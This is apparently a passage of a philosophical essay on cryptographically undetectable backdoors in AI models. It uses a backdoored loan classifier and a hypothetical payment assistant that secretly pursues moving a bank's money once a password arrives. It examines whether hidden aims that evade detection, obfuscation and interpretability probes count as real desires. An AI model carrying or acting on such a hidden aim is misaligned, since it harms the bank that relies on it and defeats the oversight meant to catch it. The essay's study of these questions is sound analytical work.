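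On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had helped them find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems or publish their methods, but they stated that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. Some of those standards use module lattices, so a practical attack on all lattices would break them. If the standards are unaffected, the findings do not include such an attack. Internet encryption does not rely on planted clique, so the announcement provides no evidence about whether that problem is hard.

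Goldwasser (2026) had argued a day earlier, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, that the foundations of cryptography are not crumbling. She supports careful disclosure of attacks on systems in use but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, a commercial interest the article declares. She is still right on her main point, that people should trust a cryptographic system because it has withstood serious attempts to break it. By that standard, there is probably less evidence that Continuous Learning With Errors and Sparse PCA are hard than there is for the problems behind internet encryption, because people have less reason to attack problems that don't protect bank transfers.

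If one of the assumptions fails, a dishonest firm will be in a worse position than a company that uses encryption. The company can switch to another system, but the firm can't recall a classifier that the bank has already copied, and the bank could run a new detection method on it years after receiving it.

### Was the backdoor there all along?

Suppose someone publishes an efficient algorithm for Continuous Learning With Errors in 2027. The bank runs it on a classifier it received in 2025 and obtains a candidate key s. When it adds s to twenty old applications, all twenty answers reverse. The bank would conclude that the algorithm had revealed a backdoor present in the classifier since 2025.

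This conclusion favours an epistemic reading of the hidden difference. The weights didn't change between 2025 and 2027, and adding s to an application would have reversed the model's answer in 2025 too. If the firm sold altered applications that year, the backdoor explains why those customers got their loans. None of this depends on what a mathematician publishes in 2027, so the backdoor would have been there even if nobody had ever found a way to detect it.

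HAWK is a real example of the same reasoning. Experts failed to find the symmetry in its lattice for two years, but nobody thinks the lattice acquired it in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI likewise write that the weaknesses they found "have always existed". But the voter in Williams's example remembers every word of her ambiguous promise and already knows everything that bears on the question, so no discovery would lead her to say that she had promised all along.

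If the backdoor is the planted vector z, an algorithmic breakthrough would show only that the model had always contained collisions. Honest models contain them too, so the breakthrough would not show whether the firm had planted one.

Some philosophers may prefer a resource-relative reading, on which whether a distinction counts as settled depends on the inquirers' computing resources. They have a good reply to the story about 2027. If an efficient algorithm for the problem exists, it also existed in 2025, although nobody had discovered it. Efficient inquiry could therefore already have drawn the distinction in 2025, so on the resource-relative reading too, the backdoor was there all along. That reading implies otherwise only if the hardness assumption is true, and then nobody will ever discover such an algorithm.

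This reply makes the existence of a fact about the backdoor depend on an unsolved mathematical problem, so people might not know whether there is such a fact. It also fails to cover a leaked key. Suppose the hardness assumption is true, and an employee of the firm gives s to the bank. The bank tests it on twenty applications and again concludes that the backdoor had been there since 2025. A defender could answer that a key is a resource, so the distinction was settled for the firm but not for the bank. But both had the same file, and s would have reversed its answers no matter who knew s.

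Single files raise a further difficulty. If the mere existence of a fast program were enough, every question about a single file would be settled, because some program has the right answer built in. A defender of this reading can avoid the problem by considering only general methods that work across a whole family of models, but then the reading applies to the family and does not clearly settle any question about the bank's file.

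The defender could instead consider only methods that people actually have. On this view, the distinction was unsettled in 2025 and became settled in 2027, and "all along" describes how things look from 2027. Similarly, people who believe the future is open can say after a sea battle that it was going to happen, without conceding that anything had settled the matter the day before. But the battle is a new event that settles the question, whereas nothing happens to the classifier in 2027. This view would also imply that facts about HAWK-256 changed during the 60 hours an AI model spent working out how to attack it.

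A more defensible position is to accept that s exists regardless of who can find it, and to apply the resource-relative reading only to descriptions that go beyond what the weights compute. If the bank found s in 2027, it could correctly say that the classifier had contained a backdoor all along, but it is much less clear that the bank could make the same kind of claim about what a model had wanted.

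## Does a backdoor that nobody can find change what the model wants?

The Fourier backdoor reverses the loan classifier's answer when someone adds the key to an application. The backdoored classifier therefore differs from one without the backdoor, but it would be odd to say that it wants anything different, because it only answers "approve" instead of "refuse" and does nothing else to get the loan paid.

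### From a flipped answer to an aim

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes what it calls a classic principle. Roughly, a system desires something when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. A system that wanted the loan paid would try another route if the bank blocked the first. The classifier can give only one answer to each application, so nothing shows whether a reversed answer is a means to an end.

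This standard doesn't require a mind. Chalmers is willing to say that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. He calls such states generalized propositional attitudes, partly to avoid arguing about whether machines have minds. But even a thermostat keeps the heating on until the room reaches that temperature, whereas the classifier gives its answer and stops.

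The pursuit must also be the system's own. Byrne discusses Christopher Peacocke's example of a brainless human body that a computer on Mars controls so well that it behaves like a person. Peacocke held that the body has no beliefs or desires, though Byrne finds this debatable. If a key holder used a backdoor to dictate a model's every step, the model would be under remote control too, and the aim would be the key holder's. A hidden difference is relevant to what a model wants only if the trigger starts something that the model plans and carries out itself.

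Suppose two AI assistants handle payments for a bank. The plain assistant helps the staff. The keyed assistant does exactly the same unless a message contains a certain 128-bit password. It then tries to move the bank's money to an outside account, and looks for another way whenever a transfer fails. Its program stores a 256-bit string instead of the password, and checks a candidate password by running it through a pseudorandom generator and comparing the result with that string. Both makers obfuscate their programs so that, as in Kalavasis and colleagues' theorem, nobody without the password can feasibly tell the assistants apart, even with the complete files. If nobody ever sends the password, do the two assistants want different things?

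### Lewis and the idle circuit

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out his beliefs and desires. These facts include Karl's history, the state of every particle in his body, and what would cause what in circumstances that never arise. How the keyed assistant would respond to the password is a fact of this last kind, so Lewis would count it as evidence. He considers a real investigator's limited intelligence, memory and endurance irrelevant to his question. He remarks that his imaginary knower would not mind trying every possible interpretation to see which ones fit, which a cryptographer would call a brute-force search.

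This evidence doesn't yet settle what the assistant wants. Lewis assumes that two beings have the same attitudes if all the physical facts about them are the same, but physically different beings may share attitudes too. The physical facts determine attitudes only through common-sense principles. One of them, Rationalization, requires the beliefs and desires we ascribe to someone to give them good reasons for what they do. Another, Charity, requires us to ascribe the beliefs and desires we think they ought to have, given their history. If the password never arrives, everything the keyed assistant does is helpful, and both principles support ascribing to it a desire to help.

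In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis, 1983), Lewis looked for a general scheme that assigns attitudes to physical states. He judged the scheme by how well it works for all beings of the same kind, including as they might have been, whereas he had previously judged interpretations by one individual's behaviour. A keyed assistant that received the password is one of these possibilities, so the scheme has to cover it. Perhaps the assistant wanted the money all along and helped the staff only to keep its access to the payment system. Perhaps it wanted to help until the password gave it a new desire. Or perhaps it never wants the money, and the password makes it malfunction.

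All of these interpretations fit the same outputs, so choosing between them requires facts about how the assistant works inside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes two examples that help. The first is a dead electrical wire attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, but it is dead now. The assistant resembles this wire if the part of the program that goes after the money lies idle until the password arrives. It doesn't want the money yet, though it is liable to start wanting it. The second example is a fragile glass in packing material, which would not break if struck, though most philosophers would still call it fragile. The assistant resembles the glass, and wants the money now, if that aim is already at work and produces the helpful behaviour as a means.

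On Lewis's view, a backdoor that nobody can find may or may not change what a model wants, and sometimes there may be no answer. Lewis thought attitudes could be indeterminate when no interpretation satisfies all the principles and several compromises do equally well. He suggested the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example. An assistant that serves a bank faithfully for years and then robs it when given a password may be another.

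Obfuscation adds a difficulty because it rewrites the program and may leave no recognisable part that corresponds to the aim. Elliott explains in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis often treated a whole system of beliefs and desires as one state and didn't assume that it divides into parts. So the aim may not need a part of its own, but something must still distinguish an assistant that already wants the money from one that would come to want it. If a thorough rewriting removes every such difference, even Lewis's all-knowing interpreter would have nothing to discover. Elliott also stresses that Lewis expected common-sense psychology to leave rare and strange cases largely unsettled. But those gaps don't depend on the interpreter's computing power, so they would remain even if the password were public.

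### Which interpreter does Davidson need?

Davidson's interpreter has less evidence. Chalmers describes the approach as broadly behaviourist, because the interpreter works out beliefs and desires from behaviour without looking inside. In Byrne's example, the evidence might include someone saying "es regnet" while it was raining. Byrne quotes Davidson's claim that what a fully informed interpreter could know about a speaker's beliefs is all there is to learn. On this view, whether the two assistants want different things depends on what "fully informed" includes.

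If the interpreter's evidence includes only what the assistants actually do, the interpreter has the same data about both and must attribute the same desires to them. If it also includes what they would do, the interpreter knows about the password. Byrne suggests that Davidson's view rests partly on the idea that meaning is public, so people can work out what someone means and believes from movements and sounds that anyone could observe. The keyed assistant's aim is public in this sense, because any clerk could watch the money leave if the password arrived, although people without the password have no feasible way to make that happen.

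The key holder can arrange the observation that would reveal the assistant's aim. This answers the objection, which a strict follower of Davidson might make, that an observation nobody can arrange isn't public. If the aim were real only while somebody could reveal it, the assistant would stop wanting the money when the key holder deleted the password from another computer, even though nothing in the assistant had changed.

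Byrne thinks Dennett's theory needs a different interpreter, an idealised onlooker who uses ordinary human methods of working out what people think but never misapplies them. This onlooker has unlimited concentration, which would not be enough to find the password in any feasible time. But Byrne also gives the onlooker every non-mental fact that ordinary people would consider relevant. That would certainly include the fact that a particular message would make the assistant rob the bank, so the onlooker has this fact from the start and doesn't need to search for it.

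### Patterns that nobody can find

Dennett compares three ways of predicting a chess computer's moves. One could use its physical make-up or its design, but both are usually too complicated, so people treat it as an opponent that wants to win. He calls this the intentional stance. According to Byrne, Dennett came to hold that a system really believes something if the most predictive interpretation of this kind includes that belief.

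Dennett's 1991 paper *Real Patterns* explains why such an interpretation can be more than a convenient fiction. A pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit list, whether or not anyone can find that description. This seems to allow for aims that nobody can find. But *Real Patterns* also says that a pattern is, in the basic case, something an observer could recognise.

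The shortest description of the assistant includes its hidden aim only if the data include what it would do after receiving the password. Suppose that describing the password check and the aim takes 500 bits. This addition saves nothing when the record contains only ordinary conversations, so the shortest description leaves it out. Now suppose the record also includes 100 actions that the assistant took after receiving the password. If "it wants to help" gives each action a probability of 1 in 1,024 and "it wants the money" gives each a probability of 1 in 2, mentioning the aim saves 9 bits per action. The total saving is 900 bits, which is more than the 500 bits added, so the shortest description includes the aim.

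A newer measure takes the observer's computing power into account. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define epiplexity as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing time can extract from a source of data X. They consider every program P that runs within the time limit and gives a probability to each possible output of the source. The best program is the one that minimises

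|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X))

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. For the best program, |P| is the epiplexity, and the other term measures what remains unpredictable.

How random a pseudorandom generator's output appears depends on how much computing time the observer has. Finzi and colleagues prove that for efficient observers, n bits of output contain almost n bits of randomness and hardly any structure. An observer with unlimited time could use the generator's rule, leaving only the seed unpredictable. With a 128-bit seed, a million bits of output therefore contain about a million bits of randomness for an efficient observer but only 128 for an observer with unlimited time.

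Even if goals were patterns in this sense, it would not follow that the keyed assistant could want the money relative to an unlimited observer but not relative to us. Epiplexity limits how long a program may run, not how long it may take to find that program. The theorem about generators assumes a random seed. Once the seed is fixed, a program that contains it can reproduce the whole output quickly.

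The same is true of the Fourier backdoor. In a network with 1,000 hidden units, the key might bring every unit within 0.01 of a half-integer, whereas only about one unit in fifty would be that close by chance. A description of the weights that includes the key can therefore save log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, per unit. The total saving is 5,600 bits, so the description is still shorter overall if the key takes 2,000 bits to write down. This shorter description is quick to use, but nobody can feasibly find it without the key.

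So an unfindable pattern can count as structure even under a definition designed for observers with limited computing power. Finzi and colleagues mention that one could consider only models that a particular training method can reach, which would come closer to requiring that a pattern be findable. They developed epiplexity to measure which data are worth training on and do not apply it to beliefs or desires. Epiplexity also measures patterns in data, and the two assistants' ordinary conversations have identical patterns for every observer.

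### Reading goals from the computation

Chalmers proposes to work out an AI system's attitudes from computational facts, such as its weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and from relevant facts about its environment. His long-term aim is thought logging, in which a program uses these facts to list the system's attitudes as they change. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move will probably win, and then the goal of making that move.

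Some attitudes are active at a given moment, and in a neural network the activations would encode these. Others persist while inactive, as your belief that Paris is the capital of France persists while you sleep, and the weights would encode those. If the keyed assistant's aim counts as an inactive goal, an efficient logger that reliably listed it for the keyed assistant but not for the plain one would be a backdoor detector, which the cryptographic theorem rules out. A logger that recorded only active attitudes would not have this problem. It could be right about both assistants as long as nobody entered the password, and the theorem does not prevent it from recording the new aim if someone did.

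Chalmers is hopeful about this project partly because researchers can know nearly all the algorithmic facts about an AI system, including what it would do under various conditions. Hidden backdoors are an exception, because they can keep researchers from knowing what a system would do under some conditions. Chalmers himself acknowledges another limit, which is that no algorithm can tell in every case whether a program will eventually halt. If a system's attitudes ever depended on whether a program halts, a logger could miss them. The keyed assistant's behaviour is computable, so a logger would be limited only by time.

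Current methods would fail much sooner. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one proposition from a network's activations, such as that there is a black piece on a certain square of a game board. Each proposition needs its own probe, trained on examples where the researchers know the truth. Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probes from beliefs to goals. Even so, he thinks a complete theory of how mental states get their content, together with complete knowledge of the algorithm and its environment, ought to determine a system's attitudes. A system could therefore have attitudes that are missing from its log, and the hidden aim would be one of them.

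### When the interpreter does all the work

But if we allow interpretations that use unlimited computation, we might seem to find hidden aims everywhere. Philosophers have made a similar argument about waterfalls. The state of the water at the top of Niagara Falls determines its state at the bottom, so we can label these states in a way that describes the waterfall as playing chess. Some philosophers conclude that what a computation means always depends on an outside observer.

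Aaronson replies that anyone who wanted to use a waterfall to play chess would need an algorithm to turn each position into a state of the water and the resulting state into a move. That algorithm would almost certainly do all the chess-playing itself. He conjectures that one could play just as well without the waterfall, using about as much time and memory.

Complexity theorists face a similar difficulty when they show that one problem is at least as hard as another by translating the second into the first. If the translation procedure can solve the second problem by itself, the translation shows nothing. They therefore restrict the procedure, for example by giving it very little memory. Aaronson thinks claims that two computations are equivalent should meet the same kind of condition.

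This condition also distinguishes the assistants. With the right codebook, someone could turn the plain assistant's polite replies into a plan to rob the bank, but the codebook would have to contain the plan. To reveal the keyed assistant's aim, an interpreter needs only to supply 128 bits and watch the transfers, because the assistant does the planning. Finding those bits would take an enormous computation, but that computation searches for an input and doesn't interpret the assistant's behavior. Aaronson's argument would therefore justify dismissing the aim if the unlocking message also had to spell out every step of the robbery, but not merely because the aim is hard to find.

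### Triggers that cannot exist

The keyed assistant's disposition could show itself, because a working password exists. Carrie Jenkins and Daniel Nolan argued in 2012 that some dispositions never could. Vetter sets out their examples in *Counterpossibles (not only) for dispositionalists*. Jane is disposed to be surprised if she can detect a round square in front of her. Heidi is disposed to produce a proof of a certain conjecture if there is one, but the conjecture is false, although nobody has yet refuted it.

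A small change would put the assistant in Heidi's position. Suppose its maker picks the 256-bit string by tossing coins instead of running the generator. The chance that some password matches the string is then at most 2⁻¹²⁸. The program still includes instructions for robbing the bank, but almost certainly no message can trigger them, so this assistant gives the same output as the plain one on every possible input. No efficient test can distinguish a coin-tossed string from a generated one, so even an examiner who could see the string and the instructions might be unable to tell whether any message could trigger the instructions.

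Vetter denies that there are dispositions with impossible triggers. She imagines Hari, an astronomer with no interest in logic. Someone who accepts Jenkins and Nolan's examples should say that Hari is disposed to make a great discovery if Hesperus is not Phosphorus, but not if Phosphorus is not Phosphorus. Yet Hesperus and Phosphorus are both names for Venus, and a disposition that involves an object shouldn't depend on which name people use for it.

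If Vetter is right, the assistant with the coin-tossed string has no disposition to rob the bank when it receives a matching password, though Jenkins and Nolan could say that it does. An engineer could still make it rob the bank by editing the program to skip the password check, but enough editing could make any assistant do the same. None of this affects the original keyed assistant, because its password is as possible as any other 128-bit string, and someone typing at random has a small but nonzero chance of entering it.

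Saul Kripke's example of "quus", from his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, also concerns untried cases. Quus gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only ever added smaller numbers, all their past answers fit both rules, and Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that they meant "plus". Similarly, the keyed assistant's past behaviour fits both "help" and "help unless the password arrives". The assistant's program determines what it will do, but that doesn't answer the sceptic. People are disposed to make mistakes, so even a complete account of how someone would answer doesn't show which answers are correct given what they meant. The sceptic could likewise ask whether robbing the bank would express something the assistant wants or would be an error.

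### Is the response only a malfunction?

One could reasonably call a response this rare an error, just as one seizure in a lifetime doesn't show that a person wants to fall down. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an account by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman that supports this view. They hold that an object is disposed to do something in certain circumstances if it would do it in a suitable proportion of the possible cases, so a sturdy block that would shatter only if struck at one exact point is not fragile. The keyed assistant goes after the money for only about one in 2¹²⁸ possible passwords, so by this standard it is not disposed to rob the bank when someone enters a password.

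But the same account implies that the assistant is disposed to rob the bank when someone enters the right password, because it would do so in nearly all of those cases. We also learn little about what someone wants from how rarely they have occasion to act on it. Most parents will never have to rescue a child from a fire, but they still want their children to be safe from fires.

Lewis's 1983 postscript suggests a better version of the reply. In a mass-produced calculator, one hardware state means that register 17 holds a particular number. In one defective calculator of the same model, that state has unusual effects. Lewis still says that the register holds the number, because that is how we interpret the state in calculators of that kind. Similarly, if the keyed assistant is a defective member of a line of helpful assistants, perhaps we should interpret its states as we interpret theirs.

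The analogy is weak, though, because the defective calculator shares a state with normal ones, while the plain assistants have no state corresponding to the hidden aim. And if the maker sold a million copies of the keyed assistant, responding to the password would be normal for its kind. Lewis concedes that it may be unclear which kind something belongs to, and that its attitudes may then be indeterminate.

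Whether a system's behaviour is a malfunction also depends on what the system is supposed to do. The bank would call the robbery a fault, but the maker who planted the aim would say the assistant had worked perfectly. According to some theories of mental content, a system's training or evolution determines what it is supposed to do. On those theories, the bank would be right if training had only ever rewarded helpfulness, and the maker would be right if he had trained the assistant to steal.

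The reply is convincing for the loan classifier, and would be for an assistant that responded to the password with one harmful sentence. It is less convincing when the assistant plans and adapts, because a malfunctioning system doesn't usually try another method when the first one fails. The reply fails if the aim the assistant pursues was already guiding its everyday helpfulness.

None of this depends on cryptography. Suppose the maker had printed the password in the manual. A clerk would be no more likely to type it by accident, and just as few of the possible messages would trigger the robbery. Keeping the password secret therefore doesn't affect whether the robbery is a malfunction or shows what the assistant wants.

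## Is practical undetectability a third kind of indeterminacy?

Keeping a password secret does not change what an assistant wants, which suggests that a hidden difference between models is simply one that most people don't know about. This is the epistemic reading, and it has two rivals. To compare them, consider one exact sentence about one loan classifier of the Fourier type, with 1,000 hidden units:

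Some key s of at most 2,000 bits brings gᵢ·s within 0.01 of a half-integer in every hidden unit.

This sentence (K) is true of a classifier with a planted key of that size and precision. There are about 10⁶⁰² possible keys, and each has a probability of at most about 10⁻¹⁶⁹⁹ of passing in an honest classifier, so K is almost certainly false of an honest one.

On the epistemic reading, K is true or false of the bank's file whether or not anyone can find out. On the metaphysical reading, a claim is true only if inquirers can establish it, so there is no fact about K if they can establish neither K nor its denial. On the resource-relative reading, K is settled for inquirers who have the key or enough computing power and unsettled for everyone else, and it makes no sense to ask which group is right. The readings disagree about K only if the problem behind the backdoor is computationally hard,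 because otherwise anyone could settle K efficiently.

### A fact with a short proof

The honest and backdoored classifiers have different weights and give different answers, and K is a claim about finitely many sums of those weights. If K is true, the key itself is a short proof of it. Anyone who has the file and s can do the 1,000 sums and confirm K in well under a second. NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers all have short proofs that an efficient algorithm can check. Most complexity theorists believe that finding such a proof is sometimes much harder than checking it, as Goldreich's 1987 survey explains. The bank has this kind of difficulty with K.

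The firm that planted s knows that K is true. Nobody can know something that isn't true, and the firm and the bank have copies of the same file. Anyone who denies that there is a fact the bank doesn't know therefore has to explain what the firm knows.

The firm could share this knowledge without sharing the key. If one-way functions exist, every true statement with an efficiently checkable certificate has a zero-knowledge proof. The bank would learn from such a proof that K is true and nothing else, so it would be no closer to finding s. The proof would not change the file, so we would naturally describe it as ending the bank's ignorance.

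This ignorance is still unusual because, if the hardness assumption is true, the bank has no feasible way of finding out by itself whether the classifier has a key, whereas someone who doesn't know a mountain's height can measure it. An honest firm may also have no comparably short proof that its classifier lacks a key, because the definition of NP guarantees certificates only for "yes" answers.

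The argument is weaker for a sentence like "this assistant wants the bank's money". The view that there is a fact about whether the assistant has this hidden desire, and that we just can't find it out, also assumes that facts about a program determine what it wants.

### Can truth outrun what people can establish?

The best-known argument that it cannot comes from the philosophy of mathematics. Dummett (1975), in *Wang's Paradox*, sets it out on behalf of constructivists, who explain the meaning of a mathematical statement by the constructions that people can carry out and recognise as proofs of it. The argument is that people can learn the language of mathematics only by being trained to carry out and record constructions, and that this training could not give anyone an idea of truth independent of our means of recognising it. If so, a statement whose truth nobody could ever recognise would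 have no truth for anyone to be ignorant of.

The argument also applies to words like "want". Children learn the word by seeing what people and animals pursue, and adults correct them when they misuse it. This training doesn't cover aims that no inquiry could reveal, so a follower of Dummett could hold that claims about such aims have no meaning.

An opponent can reply that K contains only familiar words, and that people understand new sentences because they understand the parts. The constructivist answers that people learn to justify a sentence with the word "some", such as "some number has this property", by producing such a number or a method of finding one, and that the sentence means that this can be done.

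Intuitionists, the most familiar constructivists, therefore refuse to assume that every statement is either true or false. But they have no reason to doubt that K is either true or false, because trying all 10⁶⁰² keys would decide it. Dummett explains that traditional constructivists accept procedures that people could complete in principle, even if the whole human race working together would never finish. The moderate form of the argument therefore leads to the same conclusion about K as the epistemic reading.

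Intuitionists also have a reason not to claim that there is no fact. Wright (1981), in *Dummett and Revisionism*, points out that they cannot accept that a statement might have no means of verification or falsification. For an intuitionist, a proof that nobody could ever verify a statement is a proof of its negation, so it falsifies the statement. An intuitionist can at most decline to call an undecided statement true or false. This is weaker than metaphysical indeterminacy, on which there is nothing to know.

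The same account of negation would give an absurd result if we applied it to what the bank can do in practice. A proof that the bank could never verify K would count as a proof that K is false, even though the firm could refute that conclusion by producing s.

### From "in principle" to "in practice"

Someone can conclude that there is no fact about K only by dropping the words "in principle". Dummett saw that the argument from learning gives a reason to drop them, because people learn arithmetic only from constructions they can carry out in practice, which excludes counting to 10⁶⁰². Strict finitists accept this consequence and allow only constructions and proofs that people can actually complete. They use the same form of argument against intuitionists that intuitionists use against people who think a statement can be true even if no proof of it is possible. Dummett reasons that if strict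 finitism is incoherent, then either the two arguments differ in some way that isn't obvious or the intuitionists' argument is unsound too.

Few people have held strict finitism. Dummett knew of only one declared adherent who had tried to rebuild mathematics on it, Alexander Esenin-Volpin. A strict finitist recognises only numbers that people can represent in practice, so which numbers exist depends on the notation. 10 to the power 10¹⁰ exists if exponents are allowed, but not if every digit must be written out.

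Strict finitism supports the metaphysical reading of backdoors only if "people" excludes the firm, which can establish K in practice because it has s. If the firm counts, K becomes unsettled only when the last copy of the key disappears, even though this doesn't change the classifier.

Dummett's own objection was what he called Wang's paradox, a version of the ancient paradox of the heap. Zero is small, and if n is small then so is n + 1, so every number is small. The paradox arises whenever "small" means something like "possible in practice". A computer that tries 10¹⁸ keys a second can search all 80-bit keys in about two weeks. Adding one bit only doubles the work, so if people can find a key of one length by searching, it seems they can also find a key one bit longer. Repeating this step 1,920 times leads to the conclusion that they can find a 2,000-bit key. But a 90-bit search would take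 about 40 years and a 100-bit search about 40,000, so the search stops being practical somewhere in this range. If facts about keys depended on practicality, they too would gradually cease to hold in this range, with no exact key length at which they stopped.

Dummett concluded that strict finitism is untenable because it requires the numbers that are small in this sense to form a collection with an upper limit but no last member. He argued that no such collection exists.

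Magidor (2007), in *Strict Finitism Refuted?*, replies that a strict finitist can hold that one more step sometimes matters. If someone keeps adding grains of sand to one side of a balance, a particular grain will tip it, even though each grain seems too light to make a difference. Similarly, reading speed and length of life set a sharp limit on how long a proof people can check, though nobody knows where that limit is.

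Magidor also argues that even a strict finitist who accepts the step can avoid contradiction. Call a number checkable if people can check a proof with that many steps. A strict finitist will reject any refutation that is too long to check, so Dummett needs a short one. If he had two checkable numbers, m and n, whose sum was not checkable, he could construct the refutation by starting from m and adding one n times. Doubling a checkable number 100 times certainly produces a number that is not checkable, which suggests that one of the doublings takes a checkable number to one that is not. Magidor answers that this inference assumes every number on the list is either checkable or not checkable. A strict finitist who shares the intuitionist's logic can refuse to assume this and ask for an actual pair, and it isn't obvious that anyone can provide one.

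Montesano Montessori (2019), in *On the Coherence of Strict Finitism*, finds this second reply largely successful but rejects the first. One could set the limit where a mathematician collapses from exhaustion, at the end of a normal working day, or after many generations of shared checking, but any choice would be arbitrary. *Strict Finitism, Feasibility, and the Sorites* (2018) instead uses unusual models of weak arithmetic to explain vague words while keeping classical logic.

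So strict finitism may well be consistent, but it is still a poor basis for denying that there are facts about hidden backdoors. It would make the truth about a file depend on things like how much electricity people can spare for a search.

### Polynomial time as the measure

In *Feasible constructivism*, Gorbow and Linnebo (2026) propose a measure of "in practice" that avoids arbitrary limits. A strict finitist imagines a computer with a fixed budget, and an intuitionist imagines one with an unlimited budget. Gorbow and Linnebo let the budget grow as a polynomial in the size of the input. They call this view feasibilism and think it fits the argument from learning better than the other two, since more complex terms take more training to learn. Adding one to a number is always feasible, so feasibilism needs no line between small and large numbers and also avoids the paradox of the heap.

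They are sceptical of Dummett's argument, but aim to show that anyone who accepts it is led to feasibilism, which is coherent, rather than to strict finitism. They write only about arithmetic. A file of weights can be treated as one very long number, so K falls within their subject, but claims about what a model wants do not.

A feasibilist accepts "for every x there is a y such that…" only if a single efficient algorithm turns each x into a suitable y and a proof that it is suitable. Gorbow and Linnebo make this exact using a weak system of arithmetic devised by Samuel Buss. If the system proves a statement of the right form for all x, an efficient algorithm finds the required y. At one point their draft claims this for every formula of that form, even those the system doesn't prove. An efficient algorithm could then find any key from the classifier alone, so if hidden keys are possible,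 the claim must be restricted to provable statements.

Whether a feasibilist can accept that every classifier the dishonest firm makes has a key depends on what x is. If x is the finished classifier, which is what the bank is given, a feasibilist cannot accept the claim, because no efficient algorithm finds the key from the classifier. If x is the list of coin tosses the firm used, which only the firm has, a feasibilist can accept it, because the firm's procedure computes both the classifier and the key from those coin tosses.

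Feasibilism also treats the claim that a classifier is backdoored differently from the claim that it is clean. Gorbow and Linnebo count a statement as meaningful if it has the form "there is a y of limited size that passes an easy check", or can be built from such statements in certain simple ways. K has this form. Its denial, that every possible key fails, does not, unless someone finds an equivalent statement that does. It would be odd if it made sense to call a classifier backdoored but not to call it clean.

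Arteche (2021), in *Strict Finitism's Unrequited Love for Computational Complexity*, doubts that polynomial time captures practical limits. A chessboard has a fixed size, so a program that examines every possible game takes a fixed number of steps. Chess therefore counts as easy in complexity theory, although there are about 10¹²⁰ games to examine. It counts as hard only when the board size is allowed to grow. For the same reason, feasibilism does not apply to a single classifier, since a search through 10⁶⁰² keys also takes a fixed number of steps.

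Arteche thinks complexity theory is really about whether a search has any structure that an algorithm can exploit. For example, a connected map of roads allows a round trip that uses every road exactly once exactly when an even number of roads meets at each junction, which is easy to check. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for deciding whether a round trip can visit every junction exactly once. Yet both questions have a definite answer for every map. Similarly, if the search for a Fourier key is hard because it lacks exploitable structure, that doesn't give us a reason to think K has no answer.

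### Randomness relative to an observer

The resource-relative reading starts from how cryptography treats randomness. In a survey from 2000, Goldreich imagines Alice tossing a coin and Bob guessing how it will land. In the first version, Bob guesses before the toss and is right half the time. In the second, he guesses while the coin is in the air. Its motion already determines the result, but he has no accurate information about the motion and does no better. In the third, he has instruments that record the motion precisely, but he can't process the data in time. In the fourth, the instruments send their data to a powerful computer, and his guesses may improve a great deal. Goldreich concludes that the randomness of an event is relative to the information and computing resources we have.

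A bank that has a classifier's weights is like Bob in the third version, because it has the data and lacks only the computation. Goldreich made the general point in 1987 that "ontologically" different machines can look the same to any observer with suitably limited resources.

A theorem about pseudorandom generators shows why one might take practical undetectability to be more than a fact about appearances. If an efficient program gets its random numbers from a good generator instead of real coin tosses, it may behave noticeably differently on some inputs, but an efficient search has only a negligible chance of finding such an input. Similarly, a bank without the backdoor key can use a classifier with a white-box undetectable backdoor for any feasible task as well as it could use an honest one, apart from a negligible difference.

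A defender of the third reading can add that people with limited powers use words such as "random" and "wants" to predict events and make decisions. If a distinction can never help them do either, they have little reason to use these words to mark it. On this view, the bank's position has a status of its own. It differs from ordinary ignorance because no feasible inquiry would improve it, and from cases where there is no fact because an observer with more resources would find a difference.

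But Goldreich also describes another conception of randomness, developed by Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin. They call a string random if no program substantially shorter than the string produces it, and one can regard the shortest program as the string's true explanation. A good generator's output looks random to every efficient observer, yet the generator and the seed together make a short program for it. Both claims are true, and the second does not become relative to observers just because the first is. K resembles the second claim because it concerns whether a short key exists. Defenders of the third reading would have to show that "wants" is more like the first.

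The comparison with pseudorandom generators also leaves out the key holder. A generator's output can replace real coin tosses because nobody who uses it knows the seed. The firm, however, keeps its key, and can use it to efficiently do something to the backdoored classifier that it could not do to an honest one. The difference between the two classifiers therefore matters to at least one party with limited computing power.

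### The verdict on a single file

The third reading also has a problem with single files. Either "print yes" or "print no" is an efficient program that prints the right answer about K for the bank's file, so the mere existence of such a program cannot settle K.

*Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) addresses the same difficulty for hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short fingerprint, of 256 bits for example. There are more files than fingerprints, so some two files must have the same one. Such a pair is called a collision, and a short program exists that prints it. An efficient program that finds a collision therefore exists for any given hash function, and the function's security depends on no human being knowing how to write that program.

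Theorists usually avoid the problem by considering a hash function drawn at random from a large family. Rogaway objects that the hash functions in use are single fixed functions, and that their designers never claimed to have drawn them at random. He suggests changing the form of the theorems instead. A conventional theorem might state that if an effective attack on some system exists, then an effective method of finding collisions exists. For a fixed hash function this is trivially true, because such a method always exists. Rogaway's version gives an explicit recipe for turning any attack on the system into a way of finding collisions, so anyone who knows how to attack the system also knows how to find a collision.

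The proof for the signature backdoor gives a recipe like this for a single classifier, because it turns any way of finding triggers without the signing key into a way of forging signatures.

This is a good answer to the objection, but it doesn't help the third reading. The recipe connects one thing people know how to do with another, and the epistemic reading is about what people don't know. Considering the whole family of models that the firm might have produced doesn't help either, because K is about one file.

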